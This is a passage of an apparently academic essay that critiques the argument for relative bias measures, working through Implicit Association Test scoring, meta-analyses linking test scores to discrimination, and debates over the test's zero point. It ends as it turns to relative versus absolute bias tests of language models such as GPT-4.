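Some premises matter more to the argument than others. The fact that the IAT is relative is not enough reason to prefer relative scores. A two-pan balance can only compare weights, and that doesn't make it better than a scale that reads in grams. The premise about predicting behaviour would make the IAT's design a reason to prefer relative scores. If experiments on models showed directly that contrasts are more informative, the argument wouldn't need the psychology.

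The premise about joint evaluation matters only to people who recommend joint tasks. Even if forcing a choice does create preferences, researchers could still ask about Mary and James separately and subtract the scores, so the case for contrasts would still hold. Problems with reference groups or noise would have a broader effect, because they would affect subtracted scores however researchers had collected them. If single scores turn out to reveal harms that contrasts miss, researchers could accept all the other premises and still have a reason to report both.

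## Why the Implicit Association Test gives only a relative score

The premise that the human measure is relative is the easiest of the seven to check, because it follows from the arithmetic. Psychologists usually report an IAT result as a D score. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, proposed it after comparing several ways of scoring tests from a public website. For a test about White and Black people, the formula is:

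D = (mean time when White shares a key with bad − mean time when White shares a key with good) / standard deviation of all the times

Suppose someone takes 600, 700 and 800 milliseconds on three trials in which White shares a key with good and Black shares a key with bad, and 800, 900 and 1,000 milliseconds on three trials in which the pairings are swapped. The means are 700 and 900, and the standard deviation of all six times is about 141. The score, D, is the difference between the means divided by that standard deviation, which is 200 / 141, or about 1.4. A real test has 120 or more such trials.

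D's divisor is easy to confuse with the one in Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size. Cohen's d divides by the spread within each pairing, which is 100 milliseconds here and would give a score of 2. D divides by the spread of all the times together. A bigger gap between the pairings also widens this overall spread, so D calculated this way can never exceed 2.

Greenwald and colleagues divided the difference in mean response times by the standard deviation because people who respond slowly produce bigger differences in milliseconds. Among strong supporters of George W. Bush or Al Gore in the 2000 US election, the undivided difference was about six times as large for the slowest participants as for the fastest. For the divided score, D, the ratio was 1.4. The full scoring procedure has further rules for errors and extreme times, but it always subtracts performance under one pairing from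 performance under the other.

### What the subtraction removes

A simple model makes the consequence clear. Call the groups A and B, and suppose that a person has four associations of varying strength: A with good, A with bad, B with good and B with bad. Each unit of association saves k milliseconds when the two things share a key, and without any associations a trial would take c milliseconds. Then:

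time when A goes with good and B with bad = c − k(A-good + B-bad)

time when A goes with bad and B with good = c − k(A-bad + B-good)

Subtracting the upper line from the lower one removes c and leaves:

k[(A-good − A-bad) − (B-good − B-bad)]

Each inner bracket is a net evaluation, meaning how much more strongly the person associates that group with good than with bad. The test measures the difference between the two net evaluations. Real sorting is surely messier than this, but in a second paper with the same title, Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji (2005) describe the IAT as the same contrast of four associations.

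Three people can therefore get the same result for quite different reasons.

| | Net evaluation of A | Net evaluation of B | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatima | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Joan | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Peter | −1 | −3 | +2 |

Fatima likes both groups, Joan is neutral about A and dislikes B, and Peter dislikes both. If k is 20, all three are 40 milliseconds faster when A is paired with good. Adding the same amount to both of a person's net evaluations leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't measure their overall level. It doesn't measure ambivalence either. Fatima's +1 for group B might come from strengths of 1 and 0, or from strengths of 5 and 4, which would mean she has strong feelings both for and against B.

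This matters when someone describes an IAT score as prejudice against a group. The usual label for a positive score on the race test, "pro-White/anti-Black", covers all three people in the table. If they had to choose between an applicant from A and one from B, they might all choose the one from A. But if only people from B were applying, Fatima would probably treat them well and Peter might not. Greenwald and colleagues write in a footnote that "implicit preference" is shorthand for a stronger association of one group with good, a weaker association of that group with bad, or both.

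Researchers sometimes disagree about which half of the contrast produced an IAT score, and they need evidence beyond the score to settle the question. In the self-esteem version of the IAT, participants sort words about themselves and words about other people. Andrew Karpinski objected in 2004 that "other" might be a very negative category, in which case a high score could reflect a low opinion of others as much as a high opinion of oneself. Pinter and Greenwald, in *Clarifying the Role of the “Other” Category in the Self-Esteem IAT*, replied with data showing that people's associations with "other" were close to neutral.

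### The case for absolute scores

O'Shea and Wiers (2020) argue in *Moving Beyond the Relative Assessment of Implicit Biases* that psychologists need separate scores for each group and can get them. By "absolute" they mean that a score concerns one group, not that it is fixed or free of context.

Some psychologists think that discrimination comes mainly from favouring one's own group, while others put more weight on hostility to outsiders. A relative score can't separate the two. It also can't show how a training course worked. If Fatima's score fell from +2 to +1 after diversity training, she might have warmed to B, moving from (+3, +1) to (+3, +2), or cooled towards A, moving to (+2, +1). Similarly, IAT scores on race in the United States became less extreme between the mid-2000s and 2016, but the scores alone don't show which racial group people came to evaluate differently.

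Ordinary questionnaires can measure attitudes to one group at a time, which provides information that a difference score leaves out. In Project Implicit's 2018 data, White participants rated their warmth towards White people at 7.28 on average and towards Black people at 7.06. O'Shea and Wiers put the neutral point at 5.5, so both ratings were clearly positive. The difference of 0.22 reflects the slight preference for White people but not the warmth towards both groups. Black participants gave average ratings of 8.50 to Black people and 6.44 to White people, so they had a much larger preference for their own group but also rated both groups positively.

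O'Shea and Wiers suspect that politeness distorts absolute ratings on questionnaires more than relative ones, because people can explain a preference for their own group as loyalty, whereas open dislike of another group is harder to excuse. Words on a rating scale can also mean different things when applied to different groups. A person may predict that a White and a Black applicant will both do "well" on a test, but give the White applicant a higher number when asked for an expected mark. An absolute measure based on reaction times might avoid both problems. O'Shea and Wiers describe unpublished results in which White participants who were warm towards both groups on questionnaires scored as negative towards Black people on such a measure, but caution that this could be an artefact of the IAT.

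### Splitting the test's own trials

The raw data seem to allow a separate score for each group, which the final score doesn't provide. Every participant sorts Black faces under both pairings, so a researcher can take only those trials and compare the ones where Black people share a key with good to the ones where they share a key with bad. Brian O'Shea and colleagues call the result a decomposed D-score, or DD-score. In the model above, it would equal B-good − B-bad, as long as the time on each trial depends only on the pairing on that trial's key.

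That assumption is doubtful because participants sort all four categories in the same block. A participant who finds "White or bad" awkward may slow down on every trial in the block, including those that need the other key. In that case, the response time for a Black face also depends on associations with White people, and the DD-score is the same relative contrast as before, calculated from half the trials.

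Nosek and colleagues used the Bush and Gore data to test whether the IAT could measure attitudes to each man separately. They calculated one score from the trials about Bush and the words that shared his key, another from the corresponding trials about Gore, and a third from all the trials. If the Bush score measured attitudes to Bush alone, it should have correlated best with people's ratings of Bush, and less well with their ratings of Gore or the difference between the two ratings. But all three scores showed the same pattern of correlations. The equivalent scores from tests about race, age, and gender and science did too. The researchers concluded that each trial reflects the comparison as a whole.

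O'Shea and Wiers reply that the full score's advantage disappeared when the researchers calculated it from as few trials as the partial scores, and that the questionnaire item about relative preference resembled the IAT more closely than the separate ratings did. They also cite a study in which DD-scores, using half the trials, distinguished people who had attempted suicide from people who hadn't about as well as ordinary D scores did. They take this as a sign that partial scores measure real attitudes toward a single thing.

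A partial score from the Implicit Association Test, meant to measure attitudes to one group, could perform as well as the full score even if it measured the same relative preference between the two groups. Equal performance therefore doesn't show which of these the partial score measures. To find out, researchers need to know whether a score for one group follows attitudes to that group more closely than attitudes to the other.

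They could also change the comparison. In a 2005 study by Michael Robinson and colleagues, relative scores favoured not smoking when smoking was compared with not smoking, but favoured smoking when it was compared with stealing. O'Shea and Wiers suggest reanalysing the data to see whether the partial score for smoking stayed the same in both tests, which would be good evidence for their view. In a different reaction-time test, designed to give absolute scores, the estimate for one category did change with the category next to it, which is discouraging.

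### Tests with only one group

A more direct solution is to remove the second group. In the single-category IAT, the participant might sort Black faces, good words and bad words, with no White faces. The Black faces share a key with good words in one block and with bad words in another. Karpinski and Steinman (2006) tested this method on soft-drink brands, self-esteem and race in *The single category implicit association test*. They found that it was internally consistent, so different parts of the test gave similar results. After removing participants who made many errors, they also found that trying to look good had no significant effect on scores.

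The go/no-go association task, which Brian Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 2001, uses a single key. Participants press it when an item belongs to one of the categories they are looking for, such as Black faces and good words, and otherwise do nothing. They have to decide quickly, so they make mistakes. As Millisecond's *Go/No-Go Association Task (GNAT)* explains, researchers mainly score the task by accuracy, with a measure from signal detection theory:

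d′ = z(share of targets that the person pressed for) − z(share of other items that the person pressed for)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose someone looking for Black faces and good words presses for 80% of the targets and 20% of the other items. Their d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. When they look for Black faces and bad words, they press for 90% of the targets and 20% of the other items, so their d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. The difference of 0.44 suggests that this person associates Black people more with bad than with good.

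*A comparative investigation of seven indirect attitude measures* (Bar-Anan and Nosek, 2013) compared these tests with the IAT and four others. More than 23,000 people completed at least one test, on race, politics or self-esteem. The researchers calculated a separate score for each category, even from tests that present two categories together, and compared the scores with what participants reported directly. The table gives averages across topics for four of the tests. In the affect misattribution procedure, participants briefly see a face or word and then judge whether an unfamiliar Chinese character is more or less pleasant than average.

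| Test | Internal consistency | Correlation with self-reports about the same category | Drop in correlation when the self-reports are about the opposite category |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT, split by category | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Single-target IAT | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Go/no-go association task | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Affect misattribution procedure | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The last column is relevant to the dispute about splitting the IAT. A partial IAT score for Black people was related as strongly to attitudes to White people as to attitudes to Black people, as Nosek and colleagues had found and as one would expect from a relative measure. The other tests separated the categories only slightly. For the single-target IAT, a correlation of 0.22 with attitudes to the category being tested would come with a correlation of roughly 0.15 with attitudes to the other category.

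The comparison may be a little unfair to the single-category tests. Participants often rated both groups close together on the questionnaires, so even the separate ratings may have been partly comparative, which would favour the IAT. This study's version of the go/no-go task also included a contrasting category, and the researchers scored it mainly by speed. But the single-target IAT had no advantage on self-esteem, where one would most expect it to have one. Its score for the self correlated at 0.14 with a standard self-esteem questionnaire that asks people to evaluate only themselves, while the partial IAT score correlated at 0.18.

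Absolute scores do badly partly because they keep errors that subtracting one score from another would cancel. O'Shea and Wiers give the example of a test in which people press "yes" or "no" according to a rule such as "respond as if insects are positive". People are generally faster to say yes than no, especially about positive words, and this inflates the score for whatever is shown. Insects therefore score as neutral, although most people dislike them. Flowers get the same boost, so the difference between flowers and insects is still accurate.

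In the notation used earlier, the test adds the same error e to both net evaluations, so subtracting one from the other removes it: (A + e) − (B + e) = A − B. The subtraction would also remove e if it were a real attitude, such as Peter's dislike of everyone. To remove the error but keep the attitude, a researcher has to estimate the error some other way. O'Shea and Wiers propose correcting the scores using each person's response to made-up words, though they admit that such words may not be neutral for everyone. They also advise researchers to include a contrasting category even in absolute tests, so that a relative score is available if there are problems with the absolute ones.

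### Models that split the score into processes

Instead of changing the test, some researchers use a statistical model to work out what produced the responses. The best known is the Quad model, which Frederica Conrey and colleagues published in 2005. It analyses errors rather than times, and has four parameters. An association comes to mind with probability a, the person works out the right key with probability r, they overcome the association when the two conflict with probability o, and when they have nothing else to go on they guess correctly with probability g. On a trial where the association points to the wrong key, the chance of a correct answer is:

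a × r × o + (1 − a) × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r) × g

If r = 0.9 and g = 0.5, someone with a fairly weak association (a = 0.2) who overcomes it half the time (o = 0.5) gets 0.09 + 0.72 + 0.04 = 85% of these trials right. Someone with a stronger association (a = 0.3) who overcomes it 69% of the time also gets 85% right. An ordinary error-based score would be almost the same for both, even though the second person has more bias to control and controls it better. O'Shea and Wiers report that research with the model suggests differences between people's IAT scores often come mainly from control.

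These two people are hard to tell apart in practice. When the association points to the right key, they get 96% and 96.5% of trials right, a difference of one error in 200 trials. Most people make few errors on the IAT, so estimates that depend on errors are often unreliable. The processes also differ in how stable they are over time, as Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) found for racial bias. The usual form of the Quad model estimates how strongly people associate one group with good and the other with bad, so it doesn't provide a net evaluation of either group.

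A later model, ReAL, does estimate whether each category is positive, negative or neutral for the participant. It needs a version of the IAT with a short time limit, so that people make more mistakes, and therefore can't be used on the millions of tests that Project Implicit has already collected. Franziska Meissner and Klaus Rothermund, who developed the model, gave participants an IAT about fruit and chocolate and then offered them one or the other during a short film. The relative score was unrelated to how much they ate, but the model's estimate for chocolate predicted how much chocolate they ate. This is the most encouraging result for absolute scores, though it comes from one study of snacks. O'Shea and Wiers note that the other category probably also serves as a reference point in this model and influences the estimate.

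### What a score of zero means

If the IAT measures a difference, a score of zero can mean only that the two net evaluations are equal. Both might be +2, or both might be −3. In *Meta-Analytic Use of Balanced Identity Theory to Validate the Implicit Association Test*, Cvencek, Meltzoff and colleagues (2021) call this indifference and distinguish it from neutrality, which would mean neither liking nor disliking a group. They agree that the IAT can show only indifference, but they and their critics disagree about whether a score of zero shows even that.

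Hart Blanton and James Jaccard argued in 2006 that the IAT's metric is arbitrary because nobody had established how much bias a given score represented, or how much more bias a score half a point higher represented. The early IAT website, for example, described visitors' results as "slight", "medium" or "strong" using the conventional cut-offs for small, medium and large values of Cohen's d. Those conventions describe the size of statistical effects in general and are not based on how people with such scores behave.

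A score of zero might not indicate indifference if something other than attitudes makes one pairing easier, such as participants knowing one set of names better. The difference in times would then be k(A − B) + b, where b is the effect of that other factor, and an indifferent participant would score b rather than zero.

Even a modest error in the zero point would change how many people the IAT counts as preferring White people. On one of the websites that Nosek and colleagues used, race scores had a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.51. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 85% of people would be above zero. If indifference were really at 0.3, the share with a preference for White people would be about 67%. Cvencek and colleagues list a misplaced zero as one possible reason why, in one large study, about 20% more people showed a preference for White people on the IAT than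 on a matching questionnaire. The other possible reasons they list are that people present themselves as unprejudiced on questionnaires and that the two methods measure different kinds of mental representation.

In 2015 Blanton, Jaccard and three colleagues used regression on data from published studies to estimate the IAT's true zero, the score of a person whose behaviour treated both groups alike. They concluded that such people tended to have positive scores, and that the usual scoring therefore exaggerates how common implicit prejudice is.

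Cvencek and colleagues object that this method can make a correct zero look wrong. The estimate they criticise is the intercept of the regression line:

intercept = mean IAT score − slope × mean score for biased behaviour

Suppose the zero is correct, the mean IAT score is 0.5, the mean behaviour score is 1 and the slope is 0.5. The intercept is then 0, as it should be. But if half the variation in the behaviour scores is random error, the slope shrinks to 0.25 and the intercept rises to 0.25. If behaviour and IAT scores are unrelated, the slope is zero and the intercept is the mean IAT score. This is a serious objection because IAT scores and behaviour correlate weakly in most studies. An intercept above zero is therefore poor evidence of a misplaced zero, although the objection doesn't show that the zero is in the right place.

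Cvencek and colleagues use balanced identity theory, which describes how associations fit together. According to the theory, a woman who associates herself with being female and with good should come to associate "female" with good. The effect should depend on the product of the two associations, so there should be no effect if either is absent. The theory's predictions therefore depend on where zero is on the scale. Suppose one woman's associations have strengths of 1 and 1, and another's have strengths of 0 and 5. The products are 1 and 0, so the theory predicts that the first woman associates "female" more with good. If one point is added to every strength, the products become 4 and 6, and the theory predicts the opposite.

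The researchers gathered 36 experiments in which 12,773 people answered questionnaires and 9,808 took IATs. They shifted the zero points by various amounts and checked how well the products predicted the remaining association. For the IAT, the predictions were best with no shift and got worse as the shift grew. The IAT results were also close to those of a simulation in which the zero was correct and the test's only problem was modest reliability. The questionnaire results fitted the theory less well.

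A further analysis is less convincing than it looks. According to the theory, any two of the associations should be uncorrelated in a sample where the remaining one averages zero. The researchers plotted 108 such correlations against the averages, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. But before fitting the line, they reversed the signs of both values for a random half of the samples, and they repeated this 19 times. If reversing one half gives an intercept of 0.1, reversing the other half gives −0.1, and the two choices are equally likely. The intercepts would therefore have centred on zero wherever the test's true zero was.

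The shifting analysis is better evidence, but it averages over tests about race, gender, age, weight, food and school subjects. The zero could be too high in some tests and too low in others and still look right overall, and the critics were concerned with race and ethnicity in particular. Most of the data also came from the researchers who devised the theory and their collaborators and students. The analysis makes it unlikely that IATs in general have a badly misplaced zero, but the race test still could. The support is more direct for political candidates. People have little reason to hide which candidate they prefer, and O'Shea and Wiers cite a 2006 analysis in which IAT scores closely followed stated preferences, with zero where one would expect it.

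### Whether attitudes are relative too

The premise that the IAT is a relative measure is therefore true, and would be even if the test's zero point were perfect, because Peter would still get the same score as Fatima. But the score is relative because of the test's design, and would be whether people had separate attitudes to each group or only a preference between them, so it can't show which they have.

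There are other reasons to think that human judgement is often comparative. People are generally better at telling which of two things is greater than at saying how great either is, and when asked about one group, they may each have a different comparison in mind. Although O'Shea and Wiers argue for absolute scores, they found that a question about relative preference correlated more strongly (0.33) with a scale measuring whether people think it acceptable to discriminate on the basis of stereotypes than did ratings of warmth towards Black people (−0.22) or White people (0.03). However, only the separate ratings show that approval of discrimination was related to feelings about Black people and hardly at all to feelings about White people.

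Unlike the IAT, tests of language models can score each group separately, unless researchers choose a task that allows only a comparison. In the word-vector version of the IAT, for example, they can calculate how much closer each group's names are to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones before subtracting one group's score from the other's.

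## Whether relative measures predict human behaviour better

Lin and Li cite one meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) for the claim that relative measures predict behaviour better. Bai and colleagues also draw on this meta-analysis, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues' *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2019).

Kurdi and colleagues screened almost 4,000 reports and kept 217, with 36,071 participants in total. Every study included an IAT or a variant of it and used behaviour towards a social group or its members as the criterion. One study measured how far participants sat from a Black person, and another measured hiring by Swedish managers.

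Each result is a correlation between test scores and behaviour, and a positive correlation means that people with more biased scores discriminated more. The average was 0.10, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in behaviour. The results varied a lot, and the researchers calculated that most correlations in this field should fall between −0.14 and 0.32. The median sample had only 40 people, too few to reliably detect a correlation below 0.43, so most of the studies are weak evidence on their own.

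### Four ways to score a behaviour

Kurdi and colleagues use the example of donations to student groups. Suppose a participant gives $10 to a White student group and $6 to a Black one. A researcher could record only the $6, only the $10, or the difference of $4. A fourth option is a relative rating, where the participant answers a single question about both groups, such as which deserves more support. A relative rating always requires the participant to evaluate the groups together, whereas a difference score can come from two separate evaluations.

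| How researchers scored the behaviour | Mean correlation with the test | 95% confidence interval | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative rating | 0.151 | 0.057 to 0.242 | 24 |
| Difference score | 0.133 | 0.076 to 0.190 | 58 |
| Stigmatised group alone | 0.085 | 0.069 to 0.101 | 202 |
| Other group alone | 0.051 | 0.022 to 0.081 | 93 |

The order is what Lin and Li would expect, but each interval overlaps with all the others. The overlap is smallest between difference scores and ratings of the other group alone, which share only the range from 0.076 to 0.081. Two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, and Kurdi and colleagues report that the scoring method mattered in separate tests that compared the categories directly. They say the advantage of relative scoring is clearest against ratings of the non-stigmatised group.

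A rough calculation from the intervals gives the same impression. The difference-score average is 0.082 above the average for the other group alone, or about 2.5 standard errors. It is 0.048 above the average for the stigmatised group alone, or about 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual cut-off of about 2. The second gap matters more because a researcher who measured behaviour towards only one group would usually choose the stigmatised group. This calculation treats the categories as independent, although some studies contributed to more than one.

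The result for difference scores is also roughly what one would predict from the two single-group results. If people's treatment of the two groups varies equally and correlates at r, then:

correlation with the difference = (0.085 + 0.051) / √(2 − 2r)

With r at 0.5, this comes to 0.136, very close to the observed 0.133. The single-group figures come partly from different studies, so the match may be a coincidence. But the calculation shows that a difference score can do better just by adding two weak tendencies, to treat one group worse and to treat the other better. Someone who recorded only the $6 donation would miss the second tendency.

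### Where the correlation of 0.37 comes from

The most striking numbers in the meta-analysis are an average correlation of 0.37 in one set of 13 studies and 0.02 in another set of six. The 13 studies had five features in common:

- The link between test and behaviour was the main topic of the study.
- The researchers scored the behaviour relatively.
- They used a standard IAT or one particular alternative to it.
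- The attributes in the test were opposites, such as fat and thin, rather than merely different, such as sad and angry.
- The test and the behaviour corresponded closely in content.

The six studies scored low on these features. Because all five features changed together, it is unclear whether relative scoring caused the gap. Kurdi and colleagues also loosened the requirements in stages, but the first stage dropped both opposite attributes and relative scoring. The average fell from 0.37 to 0.23, and it is unknown how much of that fall came from the change in scoring.

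At least two of the other features may partly reflect how researchers work. Some researchers may have made the link between test and behaviour their main topic only after finding one, as Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge. Close correspondence went with higher correlations when the people judging it knew the studies' results, but the association was not significant when a judge did not know them. The 0.37 also rests on 24 of the 2,240 correlations in the meta-analysis, and Kurdi and colleagues picked the features after seeing them go with higher correlations in the same data. A new set of studies with all five features would probably produce a lower figure.

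### A relative test matched with a relative behaviour

Kurdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of scoring. The first is that the IAT is itself relative, so it matches a relative measure of behaviour. An invented example shows how much matching can do. Suppose that attitudes to groups A and B vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1, and that people also differ in general generosity, with a variance of 0.5. Each donation equals the donor's attitude to that group plus their generosity. If the tests measured attitudes perfectly, the correlations would have these sizes:

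| | Difference between the two donations | Donation to B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relative test (attitude to A minus attitude to B) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Test of attitude to B alone | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Each test better predicts behaviour of the same form, whether comparative or single-valued. Real correlations are far lower because both tests and behaviour contain error, but the pattern would be similar.

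The meta-analysis's figures on scoring compare the two cells in the top row, where researchers nearly always used a relative test but scored the behaviour differently. Lin and Li's claim is about the measure of bias, so to support it one would have to compare the two cells in a column, holding the behaviour fixed and replacing the relative test with a test of one group.

In one comparison between tests, Kurdi and colleagues found that standard IATs had an average correlation of 0.101 with behaviour, while a pooled category of variants had 0.055. The pool includes the single-category IAT and the go/no-go task, which can measure attitudes to one group. It also includes a shorter IAT, a personalised one and a paper-and-pencil one, which normally compare two groups as the standard test does. The variants might have predicted behaviour less well because some were less relative, or because they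 were less reliable.

The evidence is better for questionnaires. O'Shea and Wiers cite research from organisational, social and personality psychology in which questions that compare two people or groups predicted outcomes better than questions about one. They think this is partly because an answer about two things contains more information than an answer about one. This research supports the claim about relative measures, but for explicit attitudes rather than implicit bias.

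### The same comparison on race and ethnicity

If matching were the whole explanation, the IAT should predict difference scores best in every set of studies. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues' *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), an earlier meta-analysis of 46 reports, can be used to check this because it sorts criteria into the same four types. Oswald and colleagues wanted to separate them because a rating of one group can't distinguish someone who discriminates from someone who treats everybody badly.

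| How researchers scored the behaviour | Black and White people | Ethnic minorities and majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rating | 0.13 (−0.01 to 0.26) | no studies |
| Difference score | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.20) |
| Minority group alone | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) |
| Majority group alone | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) |

In the studies of Black and White people, difference scores predicted behaviour best. They were significantly better than ratings of White people alone, but not significantly better than ratings of Black people alone. Relative ratings did slightly worse than ratings of Black people alone. In the studies of ethnic groups, difference scores had the lowest correlation with behaviour of the three, but none of the gaps was significant, and the figure for ratings of the majority group alone comes from only four samples.

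The advantage in the race studies also depends on the type of behaviour. When participants judged other people, for example by rating their academic ability, difference scores and scores for Black people alone both had a correlation of 0.19. When the behaviour was subtle, such as posture during a conversation, the correlation was 0.14 for difference scores and zero for scores for Black people alone. About two thirds of the difference scores came from studies of subtle behaviour, while more than half of the scores for Black people alone came from studies of judgements. The overall difference between the scoring methods therefore partly reflects the types of behaviour studied.

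Oswald and colleagues concluded that the IAT was a poor predictor of everything except brain activity, which they didn't regard as discrimination. Its overall correlation was 0.14, about the same as the 0.12 for questionnaires. On that reading, the dispute over scoring is a comparison of weak predictors.

### The reply, and the puzzle about White people

In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) replied that the low average came mainly from the choice of studies. Greenwald and three colleagues had found a correlation of 0.236 for race IATs in a 2009 meta-analysis, which included only results where theory or the original researchers predicted a link. Oswald and colleagues included many others, among them 33 correlations between a race IAT and the treatment or judgement of White people. The original researchers did not report 20 of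 these and did not treat the other 13 as tests of whether the IAT predicts behaviour. Applying the 2009 inclusion rules to Oswald and colleagues' data raises the average correlation for race from 0.148 to 0.204.

Greenwald and colleagues concede that researchers had no strong theoretical reason to expect race IAT scores to be uncorrelated with treatment of White people. The score depends equally on evaluations of both groups, and favouring one's own group is well known to lead to discrimination. If both evaluations reflected attitudes that guide behaviour, the score should predict treatment of both groups. The near-zero correlations with treatment of White people suggest that evaluations of White people added little to the score's predictions of behaviour, and perhaps weakened them.

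Greenwald and colleagues also argue that weak correlations can matter a great deal. Their example is police stops in New York, where they assume a correlation of 0.148 between officers' IAT scores and how disproportionately they stop Black people. If every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it, the gap between stops of Black and White people would shrink by nearly 10,000 a year. This estimate assumes that the scores reflect something that causes the stops, and it uses the variation between precincts in place of the variation between officers. In their 2015 rejoinder, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and colleagues maintained that all the meta-analyses, including the one from 2009, show that the IAT predicts discrimination poorly.

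Kurdi and colleagues make a similar argument about hiring, but they wrongly treat a correlation as a measure of whom employers favour on average. They suppose that an equally qualified man and woman apply for each of 5.7 million jobs, and calculate that a correlation of 0.10 between implicit gender bias and hiring would give men about a million more jobs than women. But a correlation only describes how employers differ from one another. If the more biased half of employers chose the man 55% of the time and the less biased half chose him 45% of the time, the correlation would be 0.10 and men and women would get the same number of jobs.

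### Discrimination as a trade-off

Kurdi and colleagues' second explanation is that discrimination often involves a trade-off, such as deciding who gets a job, money or help. This supports a stronger claim than matching does. If the behaviour is itself comparative, a contrast measures more of what people mean by discrimination, regardless of the test used to predict it.

However, a strict trade-off can't explain why difference scores would do better than single ratings. Suppose participants have to divide exactly $16 between the White and the Black student group. Someone who gives the Black group $6 must give the White group $10, and the difference is always $16 minus twice the Black group's share. The donation to one group then determines the difference, so both correlate equally strongly with the IAT. Trade-offs might still make people discriminate more than they would if they could be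 generous to everyone, but that would be an effect of the task and not of the scoring.

Kurdi and colleagues cite Carlsson and Agerström's *A closer look at the discrimination outcomes in the IAT literature* (2016) for the idea of trade-offs, but that paper weakens the case that relative measures predict behaviour well. Carlsson and Agerström examined the criteria from Oswald and colleagues' meta-analysis and decided that many, including voting preferences and brain activity, did not measure discrimination. Among the rest, discrimination was close to zero on average and varied widely between studies. They concluded that there is little evidence that the IAT can meaningfully predict discrimination. An average near zero doesn't rule out a link, since some participants may have favoured one group and some the other, but it raises doubts about whether these experiments captured much discrimination.

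Carlsson, Agerström and colleagues develop the conceptual argument further in *A Primer on the benefits of differential treatment analysis* (2018). They argue that discrimination is comparative by definition, so behaviour towards a single group is at best a stand-in for it. They also think that relying on this stand-in leads to circular reasoning. Without a second group, the only sign that a behaviour reflects discrimination is its correlation with the bias test, and that same correlation is then used as evidence that the test predicts discrimination.

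Their main example is a 2007 study by Heider and Skowronski, in which White students played a game with a Black partner and a White partner and could cooperate or not. Students with more biased IAT scores cooperated less with the Black partner, and Heider and Skowronski concluded that the test predicted cooperation. But these students also cooperated less with the White partner, and the correlation was nearly as strong (−0.18, compared with −0.21 for the Black partner). When Blanton and Mitchell reanalysed the data using the difference between partners, the effect disappeared, and Heider and Skowronski published a correction.

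Carlsson and colleagues also simulated a study in which 200 Swedish students shared money with a Syrian and a Swedish partner. Attitudes to Syrian refugees correlated at 0.36 with the amount given to the Syrian partner and at 0.39 with the amount given to the Swedish partner, but did not correlate with the difference. The simulated students gave the Syrian partner about one euro less on average, but the attitude measure predicted only how generous they were. Looking only at the Syrian partner would have wrongly suggested that attitudes predicted discrimination. A single-group analysis can also miss discrimination, for example when a biased person treats Black people normally but does favours for White people.

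This is a good argument for using a comparison of how people treat two groups as the criterion, but it leaves open whether the test that predicts the criterion should also be relative.

### Changing the test instead of the behaviour

Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023), in *A comparative investigation of the predictive validity of four indirect measures*, randomly assigned visitors to Project Implicit's research site to one of ten topics, such as race, age, disability or weight, and to one of four tests. Three tests involved both the stigmatised group and a comparison group: the IAT, a task in which participants sort pairs of items, and a priming task in which a face appears briefly before a word that participants classify. The fourth, the single-category IAT, involved only the stigmatised group. Participants also answered 25 questions about their assigned topic, on matters such as the policies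 they supported, their contact with the group, and how they expected to react when meeting its members. Across the ten topics, the study measured 250 outcomes and included more than 120,000 people.

The single-category IAT was clearly the best predictor, even after the researchers controlled for self-reported attitudes. Follow-up analyses suggested that associations with the non-stigmatised group had weakened the predictions of the other three tests, which fits the near-zero correlations for White people in the earlier meta-analysis. The single-category IAT's advantage is the opposite of what one would expect from Lin and Li's claim. The samples were much larger than in most of the studies that Kurdi and colleagues pooled, with a median of 1,308 people per test of prediction.

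The choice of questions should, if anything, have favoured the standard IAT, because the researchers had replaced 17 questions from an earlier version that did not reliably correlate with standard IAT scores. But the single-category test had 192 scored trials, compared with 120 for the standard IAT, and more trials usually make a score more reliable. Bar-Anan and Nosek's earlier comparison of seven tests found no differences in how well the tests predicted outcomes, but it included only six outcomes.

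Matching could also explain this result. If most of the 250 outcomes concerned only the stigmatised group, as questions about contact with a group naturally do, then a test of that group alone had the same advantage that the IAT has with difference scores. The outcomes were also answers to questions rather than observed behaviour. A fairer comparison would give some people a relative test and others a single-group test of the same length, then record how each person treats members of both groups. Researchers could then fill all four cells of the table above from the same experiment.

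## Whether comparison reveals more bias in language models

Researchers can give a language model, unlike a person, the same decision many times, asking about two people together in some runs and one person alone in others. The best-known attempt to test the value of comparison this way is *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper in which GPT-4 wrote "black" beside "agony". GPT-4 showed more bias on average when it had to choose between two people, but its answers about one person at a time also followed stereotypes, as subtracting one group's answers from the other's shows. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that "Relative, not absolute, decisions reveal more biases".

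Bai and colleagues tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They ran a pilot on six models between December 2023 and January 2024, and the main tests between March and May 2024. The scores describe models that are now old, but other researchers still use the tests.

The 21 stereotypes came from earlier IAT studies. Nine concern race, four gender, three religion and five health. One of the health stereotypes compares foods such as cake and fruit. Each test used 33,600 prompts, with four wordings run 50 times each for every stereotype and model.

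### The word test and its formula

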